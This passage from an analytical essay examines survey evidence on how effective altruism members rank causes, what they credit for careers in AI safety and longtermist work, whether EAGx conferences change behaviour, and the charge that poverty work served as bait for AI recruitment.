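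In 2015, the first year of the survey, global health and poverty led clearly. This supports Hutchinson's claim that people focused on AI were then a minority, even though Matthews heard mainly about AI at that summer's conference. Ratings of most causes rose until 2020. Ratings of AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since Rethink Priorities first asked about them, and no other cause has gained since 2022. Climate change and mental health had their lowest ratings in 2024. AI caught up with poverty over nine years, without a sudden jump when ChatGPT appeared.

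Members' reasons for rating AI highly may have changed too. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating rose. A reader asked why anyone would still class AI as a longtermist cause when many people expected trouble within ten years. Pedersen and Moss don't class it that way in their report, but one of them replied that people who rated AI highly set aside nearly twice as much for longtermist work as others did, and were more likely to agree that effects on the distant future matter most. So growing belief in longtermism can't explain the rise in AI's rating, though longtermists are still the most likely to rate AI near the top.

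Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. Their answers depended much more on how engaged they were than on age, sex or ethnicity:

| Share of resources for | More engaged members | Less engaged members |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Causes that help people in the near term | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Because CEA selects for engagement, the audience at EA Global probably resembles the engaged respondents in the first column more closely. Yet even they gave longtermist causes well under half, whereas CEA had believed that highly engaged members would give more than half to existential risk alone. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Pedersen and Moss let people judge their own engagement and counted everyone who called it high or considerable, while CEA may have had a smaller group in mind.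 Even so, existential risk made up 64% of the cause-specific content on the main stages in 2023, a larger share than engaged members gave to longtermist causes in the survey a year later.

### What people credit for their careers

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people in longtermist work about what had led them there. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it or its advisers expected to do a great deal of good, and at most 217 answered any one question. Respondents rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them.

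Seven influences did well on every measure: CEA, 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, Bostrom's institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Most of CEA's credit came from EA Global and EAGx, but no influence received more than a tenth of the total. When people could also credit individuals they had met, conversations and other direct contact received about 30% of the credit, twice as much as books and articles. This is consistent with reports from some attendees to CEA that meetings were among the most valuable parts of a conference.

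Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories". Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had already gone into the work or seemed likely to, so it heard very little from those who had started in that direction and given up. Most of the effects respondents described probably dated from 2015 to 2018, when many of the surviving talks were given.

A second survey, in 2023, makes it possible to put a number on conferences. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, has the results for 329 people. They included employees of AI companies, staff at policy and research organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each listed the four things that had mattered most to their career, without choosing from a menu:

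| Influence | Share listing it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |

About one person in eight, 38 in all, credited a conference. The table doesn't list talks separately, so some of them may have been thinking of a talk and others of a job they heard about in conversation. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022.

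Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it wanted to assess, and that people who knew who was asking may have been readier to mention programmes it funded. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the recruitment method still makes the sample less representative. The post was also written by someone whose team gave away over $150 million in 2025 to support this kind of work, and it argues for putting more effort into that work.

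The 12% is the share of people in the field who credit a conference, so it doesn't measure how often conferences change careers. For that, an organiser would want to know what share of attendees entered the field because of a conference. Suppose 1,000 people attend and 50 later work on AI safety. If all 50 name the conference as important, it looks very effective. But 45 of them may have attended because they already meant to work on AI safety, in which case the conference recruited only five people. Asking the 50 more questions wouldn't reliably identify those five, since people can't observe what they would have done otherwise.

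The post's stories show how hard it is to credit a single event. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, found the effective altruism community in 2020 when a friend came across an online student summit run by CEA. A workshop in 2022 then convinced him that AI safety was very important, and he got his present job through someone he met while teaching at a summer programme. Adam Kaufman thinks a conversation with Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat probably made the difference in his joining Redwood Research. The grant-maker says it cherry-picked the stories, so they illustrate routes into AI safety but don't show which are common.

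### Comparing attendees with people who stayed away

CEA's surveys of its attendees show only what people liked. SEADS, a group of Swiss data scientists in the movement, analysed the answers from 2016 to 2020 for CEA, using people's willingness to recommend the conference as its measure of value. People can, however, recommend a conference that didn't change their work. Willingness to recommend was more closely linked to feeling welcome and making connections than to enjoying the speakers. A commenter thought the influence might run the other way, with people who were happy for other reasons also remembering that they felt welcome.

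CEA has also used attendee surveys to compare types of event. It estimated that EAGx conferences were about 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective at helping people build their networks as the retreats it funded. The comparison is useful for budgeting, but it relies on what attendees reported and doesn't include people who went to no event.

The *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* did include such people. It compared attendees of EAGx conferences in 2023 with others who already had some contact with the movement but didn't attend that year. Both groups described their recent behaviour and current attitudes at the start and again six months later. The researchers then subtracted one change from the other. If attendees went from 4 meetings with other members to 6, for instance, and the comparison group went from 2 to 3, the estimated effect would be:

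(6 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 1 meeting

The study found no difference in how the two groups' behaviour or attitudes changed. A commenter objected that attendees are already so committed that they could hardly become more so. Attendees did have more friends in the movement and go to more events than the other group, both before and after the conference. Another commenter replied that the calculation already allows for different starting points. The conference could have had a large hidden effect only if attendees would otherwise have lost interest, unlike the other group, and the conference offset that loss almost exactly.

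The small sample is a more serious problem. The analysis had about 38 attendees and 40 people for comparison, and 41% of the attendees had dropped out before the follow-up. A commenter calculated that the study had a 22.8% chance of detecting a real effect of roughly the size it observed. The result counts against the idea that an EAGx conference transforms most attendees, but it can't exclude a modest average effect. If a conference changed one career in a hundred, the effect could easily fail to show up in an average over 38 people.

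CEA could study this better because it rejects some applicants to EA Global. The people it narrowly admits are probably much like those it narrowly rejects. If CEA followed both groups for several years, a difference in how many went into AI safety would be much better evidence than people's recollections. The comparison would need many more than 78 people, and it would still be imperfect because CEA sends some rejected applicants to EAGx.

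### The charge that poverty is the bait

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a much fuller version of Techdirt's charge of bait and switch in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). She argues that effective altruism has worked on two levels from the beginning. For the public and new recruits it was about giving effectively to the poor, while at its core it was about AI, existential risk and other ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted since the early 2000s.

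She spent four years reading what the movement publishes online and based the paper on 4,836 texts, including 849 from the EA Forum. She didn't interview anyone, because CEA gives members careful guidance on talking to outsiders and she expected them to be more candid with each other. She found that the same phrase could mean different things to different audiences. For newcomers, being open to counterintuitive ideas means accepting that treating diarrhoea may do more good than a famous charity, while for more involved members it means accepting that AI safety may do more good than treating diarrhoea.

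Gleiberman also points to people's careers. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. In 2011 Nick Beckstead was writing about existential risk for his doctorate while appearing in the media as someone dedicated to ending poverty. CEA described its outreach as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom. The survey team wrote in 2017, in a passage she quotes, that new members usually came for poverty relief and that AI seemed "more appealing with time and further exposure".

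This is good evidence that leaders cared about AI early and that the movement's public messaging was mostly about poverty. It is weaker evidence that anyone hid anything. Most of her sources are posts that the leaders wrote under their own names on public websites, and she describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". She also does not doubt that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. Beckstead may have talked about poverty on television because the presenter asked about it, or because he cared about both poverty and AI.

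The surveys can show how common the path was. In 2019, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those who changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or existential risk. These groups must overlap, because together they come to 111%, so at least 11% of those who changed had gone all the way from poverty to the long-term future. At most 54% had. As shares of everyone who answered:

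at least 0.42 × 0.11 ≈ 5%

at most 0.42 × 0.54 ≈ 23%

Some respondents had followed the path that critics describe, but fewer than one in four, and perhaps only one in twenty. Some of these people will have moved to work on pandemics or nuclear war rather than AI. The figures also leave out anyone who came because they cared about poverty, disliked what they found and left before the survey.

Zach cites the same 42% with pride because it suggests that members listen to one another and change their minds. He changed his own mind in a similar way. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, failed, and then told him that Open Philanthropy was hiring. He joined because he wanted a career helping others as much as he could, and managed grants for global health and farm animal welfare. At first he thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in technology. He began to take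 it seriously only after many hours of talking with people in the movement who shared his values and often gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. Gleiberman would say that the movement's credibility on poverty helped convert him to AI. But the friend had been urging him to work on AI for years before he took the job, so his case is a poor example of deception.

CEA says it wants to represent the movement fairly to newcomers and avoid "bait and switch" tactics. Its figures partly support this, because a third of its introductory content was about existential risk. Someone who worked through the handbook would have read about AI early on. But the figures describe CEA's recent practice, and Gleiberman's argument is mostly about the years when most people discovered the movement through popular books, talks and newspaper columns on giving.

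The gap between more and less engaged members could be further evidence of steering, but it could also arise without anyone changing their mind. For example, 100 people might join, 70 because they care about poverty and 30 because they care about AI. Half of the poverty group might leave, perhaps because they can donate to malaria charities without attending anything, while the AI group stays because the jobs and events suit it. The movement would then have 35 people who favour poverty as a cause and 30 who favour AI, raising AI's share from 30% to 46%. Rethink Priorities itself warned against reading too much into the link between involvement and choice of cause.

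*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) describes a different route, in which poverty plays no part. Its imaginary recruit is a computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and goes to work for a company that builds language models. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting and research in AI safety support each other, so a newcomer learns what counts as good evidence from the same people who offer career advice. They studied forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but not conferences.

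The paper's argument got little useful criticism on LessWrong, where a reader complained that the introduction was hard to follow and didn't make the findings clear. The argument raises a difficulty for the surveys in this section, nearly all of which come from organisations inside the movement. For example, a respondent who says that a university group improved their career is using that group's idea of a good career.

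To test the recruitment charge properly, researchers would need to ask people when they join what attracted them and what they think the movement is about, then ask them again each year, including those who leave. Rethink Priorities has come closest, with a supplement to its survey in 2023. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* lists a question on whether people would have got involved if effective altruism had supported different causes. But people who had stayed were guessing what their younger selves would have done, and those who had left were the least likely to answer.

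It may be getting late to collect this evidence. The grant-maker at Coefficient Giving thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter it directly. Andreu, the newcomer who counted forum threads, arrived expecting the opposite of what the critics did, namely that the movement's leaders were using the excitement about AI to draw people towards more pressing problems.
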